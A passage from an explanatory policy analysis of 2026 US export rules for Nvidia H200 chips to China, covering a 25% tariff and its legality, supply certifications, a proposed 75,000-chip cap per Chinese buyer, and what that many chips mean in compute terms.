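CNAS and IAPS both inferred from this overlap that the administration meant to approve only the H200 and the MI325X.

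American users are mostly exempt. The tariff doesn't apply to chips for US data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, civilian industry or the public sector, and the Commerce Secretary can add further exemptions. A company that brings H200s into the US before selling them to a customer in a country such as Japan would have to pay the tariff, but it could avoid this by shipping them directly, since only chips for buyers in China need to be tested in the US.

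At the reported Chinese price of $27,000 per H200, the charge would be $6,750 per chip, or about $506 million for a company that bought 75,000. The tariff applies to the value at import, which may be lower than the final price. A million chips would bring in $6.75 billion, IAPS's estimate of the most the charge could raise and about 0.13% of US federal tax revenue in 2025. Actual revenue must have been far lower at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong.

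### Is the charge legal?

The Supreme Court has read the Constitution's ban on export taxes broadly, striking down taxes on shipping documents and on insurance for exported goods because they burdened exporting. But it has allowed general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it uncertain whether the 25% charge is a banned export tax or an allowed general tax.

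The government can argue that the 25% charge is an import tariff. The importer pays it when the chips arrive, an H200 made in America for export to China wouldn't incur it, and some chips imported for American use might. The proclamation's annex gives some support for the last point. It defines a US data centre as one with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load, so someone importing H200s for a smaller site might have to pay unless another exemption applied.

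The counterargument is that the chips enter the US only because BIS requires a test there before they can go to China. The exemptions are so broad that the charge is likely to apply to few other chips. The government could also call the charge a fee for a service, which the Constitution permits, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Such a fee should roughly match the cost of the service, and testing a sample of chips doesn't cost a quarter of the shipment's value.

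The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars any fee "in connection with" the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application. The BIS rule doesn't mention the 25% charge, which is formally a tariff imposed under a different law. But the rule and the tariff took effect on the same day and carry out the same announcement. No court appears to have ruled on how broadly "in connection with" applies.

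The tariff's legal basis is Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court has accepted tariffs and fees under this section. But the Commerce Secretary's complaint was that the US makes too few chips and depends on foreign factories, and taxing chips that pass through the US on their way to China does little about that. Trump had also announced the 25% charge on 8 December, two weeks before the Secretary delivered the report that is supposed to justify it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a court might see the arrangement as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

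The legal arguments against the charge look stronger than those for it, because nearly every feature of the tariff makes sense only as a way of taxing sales to China. But a court may never rule on them. Nvidia and AMD have little reason to sue, since the government could respond to losing by refusing them licences, and it isn't clear who else has the legal right to sue. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but only to see company records. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on Section 232, and Trump's second-term tariffs under it have drawn few major challenges, according to an article carried by WITA, a trade policy association.

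### Would sales to China take chips from American buyers?

The rule's most demanding condition concerns supply. The exporter has to certify, with supporting data, that sales to China won't delay any order from a customer in the United States. This applies to all its advanced chips, so a late delivery of Nvidia's gaming chips would count. The exporter also has to certify that production for China won't use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users, including chips designed by other companies.

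IFP tested this condition in March 2026 by separating the H200s that Nvidia already had from those it would have to make. It found only weak evidence that selling the existing stock to China would harm American buyers. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s left in late 2025, when few customers were ordering them. That would be enough for nine Chinese companies to buy 75,000 each.

Even so, IFP thought that some American customers might want the chips at the $27,000 that Chinese buyers reportedly paid. H200s cost $30,000 to $34,000 online in the US, though some large customers could reportedly get them for as little as $17,000. The price of renting an H200 also rose during 2025, from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00, which suggests that demand for the computing power was still strong. Confirming whether American customers wanted the chips would require Nvidia's order data, which is private.

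For new production, IFP's case is much stronger. An H200 needs a processor from TSMC, high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two. All three were scarce in 2026. TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its most advanced production was about three times its capacity, and the major memory makers had sold out for the year. A factory can therefore make more H200s for China only by making less of something else.

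IFP used memory to estimate how much computing power the US would give up by exporting H200s. An H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight of the same type, so the memory for one H200 would supply three quarters of a B200. On this calculation, making 75,000 H200s for one Chinese company would leave American buyers with about 56,000 fewer B200s. The US would give up about 27,000 TPP for every 15,800 that China gained, or 1.7 times as much. IFP presents this ratio as a maximum, since it assumes that memory makers can't increase output at all and that the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s.

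Nvidia's decisions support IFP's argument. By early March, it had made about 250,000 more H200s. It then stopped and moved the TSMC capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Reuters' *Nvidia Shifts to Next-Gen Vera Rubin Production After H200 Sales Blocked*. If Nvidia could use that capacity for Rubin, H200 production had been taking capacity from Rubin. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company was restarting H200 production for China (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026)).

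The trade lawyer Thomas Howell argues in *Export Controls*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that there is no trade-off because the H200 and Vera Rubin use different manufacturing processes, memory and packaging. These differences do make it harder to switch production quickly. But IFP found that TSMC's processes for the two chips share 85% to 90% of their equipment, and that two of the three big memory makers use the same production process for both generations of memory. Howell also compares the H200 only with Rubin, although the B200 is closer to the H200 and the rule covers both. He also says that Nvidia is giving newer chips priority for capacity, which it wouldn't need to do if the supply chains were separate.

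In December 2025, three months before IFP published its estimate, an Nvidia spokesperson said that licensed H200 sales to China would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States", according to *Nvidia considers increasing H200 chip output due to robust China demand*, a Reuters story republished by LexisNexis. The statement included no figures and covers only part of what the rule requires. Nvidia could supply all of its American customers on time and still take TSMC capacity that Google or Amazon would have used for their chips.

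Nvidia could therefore probably make the certification in good faith for much of its old stock, but not easily for new H200s while factories were full. McGuire expected a strict reading of the rule to block most exports and a loose one to protect very little. BIS would struggle to prove a certification false in either case, because the exporter can't see TSMC's order book and TSMC doesn't have to certify anything. American customers with late orders could complain, but they would have to show that exports to China caused the delay.

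IFP wrote questions that BIS could ask TSMC and the memory makers directly, such as whether other American customers were waiting for the same capacity. BIS had the power to ask these questions, but its leadership may not have wanted a long inquiry. Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

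## The March 2026 proposal to cap each Chinese customer at 75,000 chips

The January rule tied H200 exports to Nvidia's American sales but set no limit on how many one Chinese company could buy. On 2 March 2026, less than seven weeks after the rule took effect, Bloomberg reported that US officials were discussing such a limit.

### What Bloomberg reported

Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reports that officials "are considering caps" on exports to any one Chinese company, and that the Trump administration "has talked about" 75,000 H200s as the limit. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone had approved the cap or set a date for it.

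The information came from unnamed "people familiar with the matter". Hawkins and King don't say where these people worked, so it isn't clear whether they wanted the cap or hoped publicity would stop it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and AMD declined to comment and Nvidia didn't respond, so no one confirmed the number on the record.

AMD's MI325 chips would also count towards each customer's 75,000-chip cap, which was less than half of what Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted. Total sales to China could still reach one million chips, a limit Trump's team had set earlier while planning how to carry out the H200 decision.

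Investors barely reacted. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 1% in late trading, and AMD's also slipped. Nvidia had no H200 revenue from China yet. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, had said the week before that the US government had so far approved only "small amounts" of H200s for Chinese customers, and that Nvidia didn't know whether China would let any in (HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reports Record Earnings As AI Data Center Revenue Soars*).

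That same week, a congresswoman asked David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, how many H200s the US had approved for sale to China. "My understanding is that none so far," Peters replied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips US official says*, Reuters interpreted his answer to mean that Nvidia hadn't sold any, which fits Kress's account. At the beginning of March, the US had licensed a small number of H200s, Nvidia had sold none, and officials were debating whether to let a single company buy more than 75,000.

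Licences issued in May reportedly carried the proposed cap of 75,000 chips each, although the *Financial Times* later put the ceiling at 100,000 (The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*).

### Why officials wanted a limit for each company

Officials who saw H200 sales as a security risk had already won a lower limit on total sales. The limit of one million chips was far below what Nvidia had originally proposed, though still higher than many officials wanted. It was also less than half of what Chinese companies had ordered by the end of December 2025, which was more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia asks TSMC to expand H200 production amid strong demand in China* (2025), citing a Reuters report. At that price, a million chips would cost about $27 billion, and one company's 75,000 would cost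 about $2 billion.

But the total limit still allowed Chinese buyers to put all million chips into one supercomputer, which was one reason for discussing a limit per company. With 75,000 chips, a company could fill a mid-sized data centre of roughly 100 megawatts.

Taken literally, the supercomputer argument is a little weak. As far as the story shows, two of the keenest buyers had asked for somewhat more than 150,000 chips each, and nothing in it suggests that any company wanted close to a million. The realistic danger was a cluster two or three times as large as the cap would allow. That is still a large difference for a company training a model, but it wouldn't turn a mid-sized data centre into a record-breaking supercomputer.

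A stronger reason for the cap is that it would hold China's total well below a million chips without reopening the argument about that number, since a few technology giants are filing most of the applications. Hawkins and King don't report this as a motive, but they do say that under the cap these companies could together receive "hundreds of thousands at most", which is presumably closer to what the unhappy officials had wanted.

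A per-customer cap also limits the damage from a single bad licensing decision. If BIS licensed a company that turned out to be buying for the Chinese military, the military would get at most 75,000 chips through that company.

### How the two limits work together

If both limits were in force, each Chinese company could buy up to 75,000 chips, and all of them together could buy up to one million. The table shows China's total if every buyer took its full allowance.

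| Companies buying 75,000 each | Total chips | Share of the one-million limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 225,000 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 375,000 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 750,000 | 75% |
| 13 | 975,000 | 97.5% |
| 14 | 1,000,000 (the last company gets only 25,000) | 100% |

The total limit would therefore have no effect unless at least fourteen companies wanted chips. Without the per-customer cap, seven companies buying 150,000 each would reach the total limit, but the cap would restrict those seven to a combined 525,000.

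In January, the Chinese government approved orders by the largest buyers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, for some 400,000 H200s, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. The cap would have limited the three companies to at most 225,000 in total, a reduction of about 44%.

The cap would have reduced China's total H200 purchases unless smaller companies bought the chips that the largest companies couldn't. They may not have wanted many, since smaller companies with less urgent computing needs were being drawn towards Chinese chips, according to MERICS.

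The Institute for Progress and the Center for a New American Security had estimated that the January rule's 50% ratio would allow between about 787,500 and 850,000 H200s, fewer than the one-million limit. On those estimates, Nvidia would reach the ratio while supplying its eleventh or twelfth company at the cap, so the one-million limit would never restrict sales of the H200 alone. It might matter if AMD's chips also counted towards it, but whether they would is unclear, because Hawkins and King write of a million "units" in one place and a million H200s in another. By November 2026 BIS had approved more than 879,000 AI chips for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

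### What would count as one customer?

The effect of a 75,000-chip limit "per company" depends on several definitions. Of the main ones, Hawkins and King's story makes clear only whether the limit covers chips from one manufacturer or two.

Export licences name an "ultimate consignee", the party abroad that finally receives the goods. If the cap applied to each ultimate consignee, a large Chinese technology group could order through five subsidiaries and receive 375,000 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security could prevent this by applying the cap to the ultimate parent company, a term it already uses in the January rule to determine whether a company is Chinese. Minority stakes would be harder to deal with. If a large group owned 40% of an AI start-up, officials would have to decide whether the start-up gets its own allowance.

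Rented compute is a bigger problem. If an AI developer bought its 75,000 chips and rented all the chips of two data-centre operators that had each bought 75,000, it could use 225,000 chips without any company exceeding the cap. The chips would probably be at different sites, which would make it harder to train one model on all of them. Running a finished model is much easier to divide between sites, because each user's request needs only a few chips.

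BIS could count the chips a company uses instead of those it owns. A company with 75,000 chips has about 657 million chip-hours a year (75,000 × 24 × 365), so officials could set that as the limit and count rented hours towards it. The January rule requires the exporter to list the Chinese customers expected to use the chips remotely, but not how much computing each will use, so officials would need to collect that information too.

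A cap on each company also does not limit how many chips can be at one site. Several companies could put their chips in neighbouring buildings and connect them, perhaps at the government's request. Each would be within its allowance, but together they would have the kind of cluster that officials wanted to prevent.

Hawkins and King don't say whether each company could buy 75,000 chips per year or 75,000 in total. With a yearly limit, one company could buy 300,000 chips over the usual four-year life of a licence, and five companies buying the maximum would together reach one million before the end of the third year. A limit on total purchases would become less generous as companies' needs grew and the H200 aged.

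The cap's effect would also depend on whether BIS counted chips when it licensed them or when Nvidia delivered them. Suppose BIS licenses 75,000 H200s for a company but the Chinese government lets in only 10,000. If BIS counts licensed chips, the company has used up its allowance and can't apply for more. If BIS counts delivered chips, the company has 65,000 left, and officials have to watch for several unused licences that add up to more than the cap.

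Nvidia's H200s and AMD's MI325s would share one allowance, according to the story. Separate allowances would have let a company buy 75,000 of each, or 150,000 in total, roughly what Alibaba and ByteDance had asked for. Hawkins and King don't mention weaker chips that the January rule also covers, such as the H100, so a company that had filled its allowance might still have been able to buy those.

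If the aim was to keep any one company from building a huge cluster, BIS would have to apply the cap to the ultimate parent company, count purchases across all years and include rented chips. A looser definition would be easier to administer, but the largest groups would be best able to take advantage of it.

### Nvidia's complaint and the case for limiting numbers

Nvidia was already unhappy with the conditions on H200 sales. According to Hawkins and King, the company accused bureaucrats of undermining Trump's vision, and at times complained that the conditions were so onerous that they might deter Chinese companies from buying any H200s. One condition was that sales to China mustn't reduce supply for American customers, which had also been a goal of failed legislation that Nvidia strongly opposed the year before. Another required Chinese buyers to screen their users, because of a concern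 that the chips would help China's military, but Nvidia dismissed that concern.

Some officials regarded the number of chips as the most important constraint. They had some room to add limits because Trump had decided that sales should go ahead, but not how. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick avoided taking sides, saying on a podcast in January that "there are plenty of people who disagree" with Nvidia's reasoning, but "this is the president's deal."

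Nvidia's complaint is plausible as it applies to the conditions on users. A Chinese cloud company might refuse to give the US government a list of its customers, whether it wanted 500 chips or 50,000. But the lack of sales by March doesn't prove the complaint right. Reuters blamed the delay on the guardrails in the US process, while Kress had said that Nvidia didn't know whether China would allow imports. Either the guardrails or a Chinese refusal could have stopped sales on its own.

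The complaint applies less well to a cap. A limit of 75,000 doesn't restrict a company that wants 20,000 chips, and a company that wants 150,000 can still buy half of them. About two weeks after the story appeared, Jensen Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production for China, as Bloomberg reported. The prospect of a cap evidently hadn't persuaded Nvidia that the market was too small to supply.

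Limits on the number of chips are easier to verify than limits on their use, because BIS can count the chips that leave the United States but depends on Chinese companies to report who uses them. When asked at a February hearing how he would enforce the restrictions on military use, Lutnick said that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed licence terms. Lawmakers then asked whether he trusted China to respect those terms too, and he deferred to the president.

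At a House hearing on 14 January, the Democratic congressman Bill Foster raised the possibility that China would use H200s to design nuclear weapons or plan military logistics. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, answered that the Chinese "already have access to chips that can work on all these", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). If he was right, a ban on military users would achieve little, but the US could still influence China's total computing power by limiting the number of chips sold.

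Opponents of the sales think even a strict cap would only reduce the harm. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told another House committee on the same day that selling the H200 was a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernisation.

The best argument against the cap is that it would work against the administration's own aims in selling the H200, which were to keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software and take customers from Huawei. The cap would restrict Alibaba and ByteDance, which are among the developers whose choice of chip matters most. If each wanted 150,000 H200s but could buy only 75,000, it would have a good reason to make its software work on Huawei's chips as well. Huawei would then gain large customers that could help it find faults in its products.

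This is a real drawback, but it was probably modest in 2026. By most public estimates, Huawei couldn't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so a company refused a second 75,000 H200s couldn't count on replacing them. It might have ended up with less computing power, as the officials who favoured the cap wanted. The objection would become more serious as Huawei's production grew.

### Why the US refused overseas use

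Most applications for H200 licences were for chips Chinese companies wanted to use outside China, people familiar with the matter told Hawkins and King. Alibaba, for example, had applied to put H200s in data centres in Malaysia.

Chinese companies had found it hard to expand their cloud businesses under US controls. They could rent Nvidia chips abroad, as Alibaba did through the Southeast Asian company Megaspeed, but they needed US permission to buy them. In November 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that when chips were scarce the company used them itself instead of renting them out, and that its cloud revenue would otherwise have grown faster. Buying H200s for data centres abroad would have given such companies more computing power to sell to foreign customers.

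In January, the Trump administration ruled out selling H200s to Chinese companies for data centres abroad. The BIS rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. At the 14 January hearing, Kratsios said that a large Chinese technology company that wanted to build a data centre in Malaysia "cannot buy H200s to do that", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026). He said the administration didn't want Chinese companies to use the chips to compete abroad with American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres.

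American companies may not have needed the protection. Hawkins and King point out that these companies planned to spend far more than their Chinese competitors. US officials would also probably have found it easier to inspect chips in Malaysia than in China. But cloud customers tend to stay with a provider once they have built their systems on it, so even a small Chinese presence could have been hard to dislodge later.

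The refusal also makes it harder to judge how severe a 75,000-chip cap would have been. Hawkins and King don't say how many of the 150,000 or more chips that Alibaba and ByteDance each wanted were for use abroad. If half were, each company's remaining demand in China would have been close to the cap, which would then have had little effect on its purchases there. If the companies moved their overseas plans to China, the cap would have cut their purchases by at least half. Bloomberg asked Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance whether they would apply for more chips for domestic use, and none answered.

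Kratsios also told the hearing that the administration was "not opening the floodgates" to unlimited H200 purchases. He cited the 50% ratio, a limit that applies to China as a whole and not to any single buyer.

### The planned meeting between Trump and Xi

The cap was under discussion a few weeks before Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping. Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported at the time that the summit would be at the end of March. People who knew about the preparations said Trump hoped to reach an agreement there on H200 exports to non-military Chinese companies.

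Nvidia needed such an agreement because a US licence alone couldn't get its chips into China. Chinese regulators had told companies to start preparing orders, but the Chinese government still hadn't said publicly that it would allow H200 imports, and it had rejected the H20 the year before.

The meeting gave US officials a reason to leave the cap unsettled. Trump could more easily offer to raise or drop a limit that his administration was still discussing than one it had published. There is no direct evidence that he planned to use the cap this way, but critics had already accused him of something similar. In January, Congressman Gregory Meeks said the administration was using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China".

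An agreement covering "non-military" companies would also have had to define "non-military". Hawkins and King report that the US government had designated, or planned to designate, three of China's four biggest technology companies as Chinese military companies, a label the companies reject. If the agreement had excluded all three, most of the largest buyers would have received no H200s, and the 75,000 cap would hardly have mattered. If it had ignored the Pentagon's list of such companies, Trump would have been approving sales to companies that his own defence department linked to China's military.

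## What 75,000 H200s mean for a Chinese company's computing power

On paper, 75,000 H200s have nearly as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, and about a fifteenth as much as the largest site in the world. A company could use them to train a very large model, though probably not on the scale of the biggest American training runs of late 2026.

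### Training a model

An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 75,000 of them perform about 7.4 × 10¹⁹, or 74 billion billion.

No cluster reaches this speed in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other, and they also break down. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s. At that rate, a cluster of 75,000 would have one about every 40 minutes. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that goes into useful training. Meta reported 38% to 43%, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster.

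Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. Training for that long at 40% utilisation gives:

7.4 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations

The result changes in proportion to both assumptions.

| Length of training | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 180 days | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |

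A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones could get up to twice as many operations from the same chips, at some risk to accuracy. DeepSeek did most of the calculations for training its V3 model this way.

To compare these totals with real models, researchers use the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per token for each weight the model uses on that token. Two of the six (a multiplication and an addition) make the prediction, and the other four work out how to change the weight. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶.

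| Model | Released | Training operations | Time on 75,000 H200s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 31 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 15 days |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 months |

The 31-hour figure is theoretical, since a model of that size couldn't keep 75,000 chips busy at once. But DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, so a full allowance would give it more than 36 times as many chips as it used for that model.

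These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but developers now rarely publish enough to repeat the calculation for newer ones. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to IFP. If that continued after Grok 4, the largest training runs of late 2026 would need around 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take 75,000 H200s more than four years. This is a crude extrapolation from one model. At the same growth rate, a company with 75,000 H200s would need the equivalent of 375,000 a year later to keep its position relative to the leaders.

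Chinese companies have also reported large training runs without Nvidia's chips. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If those accelerators were as fast as Huawei's Ascend 910C, they would match about 38,000 H200s, or about half the proposed cap.

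### Why 75,000 chips need about 100 megawatts

Nvidia rates the H200 at up to 700 watts, so 75,000 can draw up to 52.5 megawatts. Hawkins and King estimate that the whole data centre would draw roughly 100 megawatts, and the other server components account for most of the difference.

Nvidia's standard H200 server holds eight of the chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. The chips account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, and the rest goes to ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, or is lost as heat in the power supplies. A company with 75,000 H200s would need 9,375 of these servers, which together could draw about 96 megawatts.

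Cooling, storage and the network between servers might add another 20%, for a total of about 115 megawatts. But servers rarely all draw their maximum power at once, so 100 megawatts is a reasonable estimate for the site.

OpenAI plans several sites of at least a gigawatt each, about ten times the power 75,000 H200s would need. The gap in computing power would be wider because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server draws about 14.3 kilowatts, 40% more than the H200 version, but does 2.3 times as much arithmetic. A gigawatt of B200s would have about 16 times the computing power of 75,000 H200s.

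Electricity is unlikely to stop a Chinese company from running all 75,000 H200s. China has plenty of it, and Huawei is already building much larger sites for chips that use more power per operation.

### Running a model for users

Memory matters more than arithmetic once a company starts serving a finished model. Take Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

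If the company stores each weight in half a byte, a common way to save space, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs two servers, or 16 chips. The two servers have about 850 gigabytes left for users' conversations. With 75,000 chips, the company could run nearly 4,700 copies.

A busy copy has to read almost everything in its memory to generate each new token. Sixteen H200s can together read 76.8 terabytes a second, so reading the full 2,256 gigabytes takes about 29 milliseconds. Each user can therefore get at most about 34 tokens a second. If the servers reach half that speed in practice, each user gets 17 tokens a second, which is still faster than most people read.

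If each copy of the model serves 256 people at once, the whole cluster can serve 1.2 million people at any moment. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions might need the model to write for ten minutes a day. With demand spread evenly over the day, the cluster could serve about 170 million such people, enough for a popular national chatbot. If it instead ran AI agents that work around the clock, it could run only about 1.2 million of them.

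These numbers depend on the assumptions, especially how much memory each conversation needs. A company that serves long documents or lets agents work for hours will fit fewer users on each copy of the model. A company with half as many chips can train the same model by taking twice as long, but it can't delay half of its users' requests for months. For a company with a popular product, the cap would therefore limit the number of users it can serve more strictly than the size of its next model.

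### How many Blackwell or Ascend chips is that?

Converting 75,000 H200s into other chips gives different answers depending on whether the comparison uses arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Number with the same 16-bit speed as 75,000 H200s | Number with the same memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 33,000 | 45,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 57,000 | 60,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 99,000 | 112,500 |
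| Nvidia H20 | 500,000 | 90,000 |

A single conversion from H200s to H20s can be misleading, because the number depends on the measure. A company would need half a million H20s to match 75,000 H200s in training, but only about 90,000 to match their memory bandwidth. It would need about 112,500 to run as many copies of Kimi K3, because each copy needs 24 H20s to fit in memory.

Many estimates of Chinese computing power use "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this is a chip's top 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100. It also cautions against relying on operations per second alone. The H200, for example, counts as exactly one H100-equivalent despite its better memory.

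Blackwell's advantage also depends on how many bits a developer uses for each number. A B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which the H200's hardware doesn't support. If a developer can use 4-bit numbers without making the model noticeably worse, about 16,500 B200s would match 75,000 H200s working at 8 bits. Nvidia also sells Blackwells in racks that join 72 chips with fast links, while a standard H200 server joins eight. Very large models run faster when all their weights fit within one group of linked chips.

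The conversion by speed probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do. DeepSeek measured the 910C at 60% of an H100's performance, and at that rate it would take 125,000 910Cs to match 75,000 H200s. Using more chips also means more servers to connect and more parts that can fail, and Huawei's unreliable software makes this worse. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years, though they could train on Chinese ones at a higher cost when they have to.

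### Compared with the largest data centres

Satellite images make it possible to compare the cap with a real Chinese site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus from the number and size of its cooling units. They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips were inside, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100s.

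By this measure, 75,000 H200s have 93% of Horinger's computing power. Estimates for Horinger range from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the H200s could have anywhere from about half to twice its computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other sites in China that were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A company that bought its full allowance could therefore build one of the most powerful AI data centres in the country.

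A company with 75,000 H200s would also need less electricity to run them than Huawei needs at its Horinger site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. An H200 in Nvidia's standard server needs at most 1.3 kilowatts. Huawei's site also took nearly three years to reach 81,000 H100-equivalents, from the start of work in October 2023 to August 2026. Its first building opened in June 2025.

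The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The reported limit of one million H200s for all of China would provide nearly as much computing power as this one site, and one company's 75,000 would provide less than 7% as much.

American AI companies also use more than one site. OpenAI had the equivalent of about two million H200s at the end of 2025, according to IFP. That is 27 times the cap, and about as many as all Chinese companies together had ordered by January 2026.

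### Compared with Huawei's output

IFP estimated that a million exported H200s would give Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. This implies that China could make the equivalent of about 250,000 H200s that year. One company's allowance of 75,000 would then equal 30% of that output, or between three and four months of China's production.

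Epoch AI's sales estimates, which Cottier and Bye cite, suggest that Huawei is a much bigger supplier. They indicate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. The 910Cs alone have the arithmetic speed of about 690,000 H200s, so the 75,000 H200s allowed under the cap would match about 11% of them.

The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because IFP's covers one year of manufacturing in China, while Epoch AI's adds up sales over a longer period. Huawei probably made many of the chips Epoch AI counts from stockpiles of TSMC silicon and imported memory, which it can't easily replace. IFP's estimate is therefore more useful for judging what new H200s would add to Chinese production, and Epoch AI's is more useful for judging what Chinese companies already have.

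Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's on either estimate. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates its total computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

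Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't meet demand in China. A company that wanted 150,000 H200s and could buy only 75,000 would have needed about 99,000 Huawei 910Cs to make up the difference in speed, almost as many as Huawei had installed at Horinger.

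### What Chinese companies already have

The largest Chinese companies would be adding H200s to the chips they already have. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s. If they were all H20s, each company's order had the arithmetic speed of about 34,000 H200s and the memory bandwidth of about 192,000. Adding 75,000 H200s would more than triple that speed and raise the bandwidth by about 40%.

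This overstates what the H200s would add, because both companies also had older Nvidia chips and bought more in 2025. Comparable figures for Alibaba are harder to find. A count of Nvidia chips would also miss part of Alibaba's stock, because its subsidiary T-Head designs its own AI chips.

Companies that also own other chips can get more out of an H200 than these totals suggest, because they could use their H20s and Ascends to serve customers and keep the H200s for training. A start-up with only H200s would have to use them for both.

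Smuggled chips may be a much larger source of computing power than any one company's allowance. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If 75,000 H200s use 100 megawatts, that is equivalent to fifteen full allowances, or more than a million H200s.

Part of their evidence is that China records 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan records in exports to China. Taiwan lists the country it ships to, while China lists the country where the goods were made, so servers that travel through Malaysia or Indonesia count as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category includes ordinary servers, but the average price on those routes was $350,000 to $450,000, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

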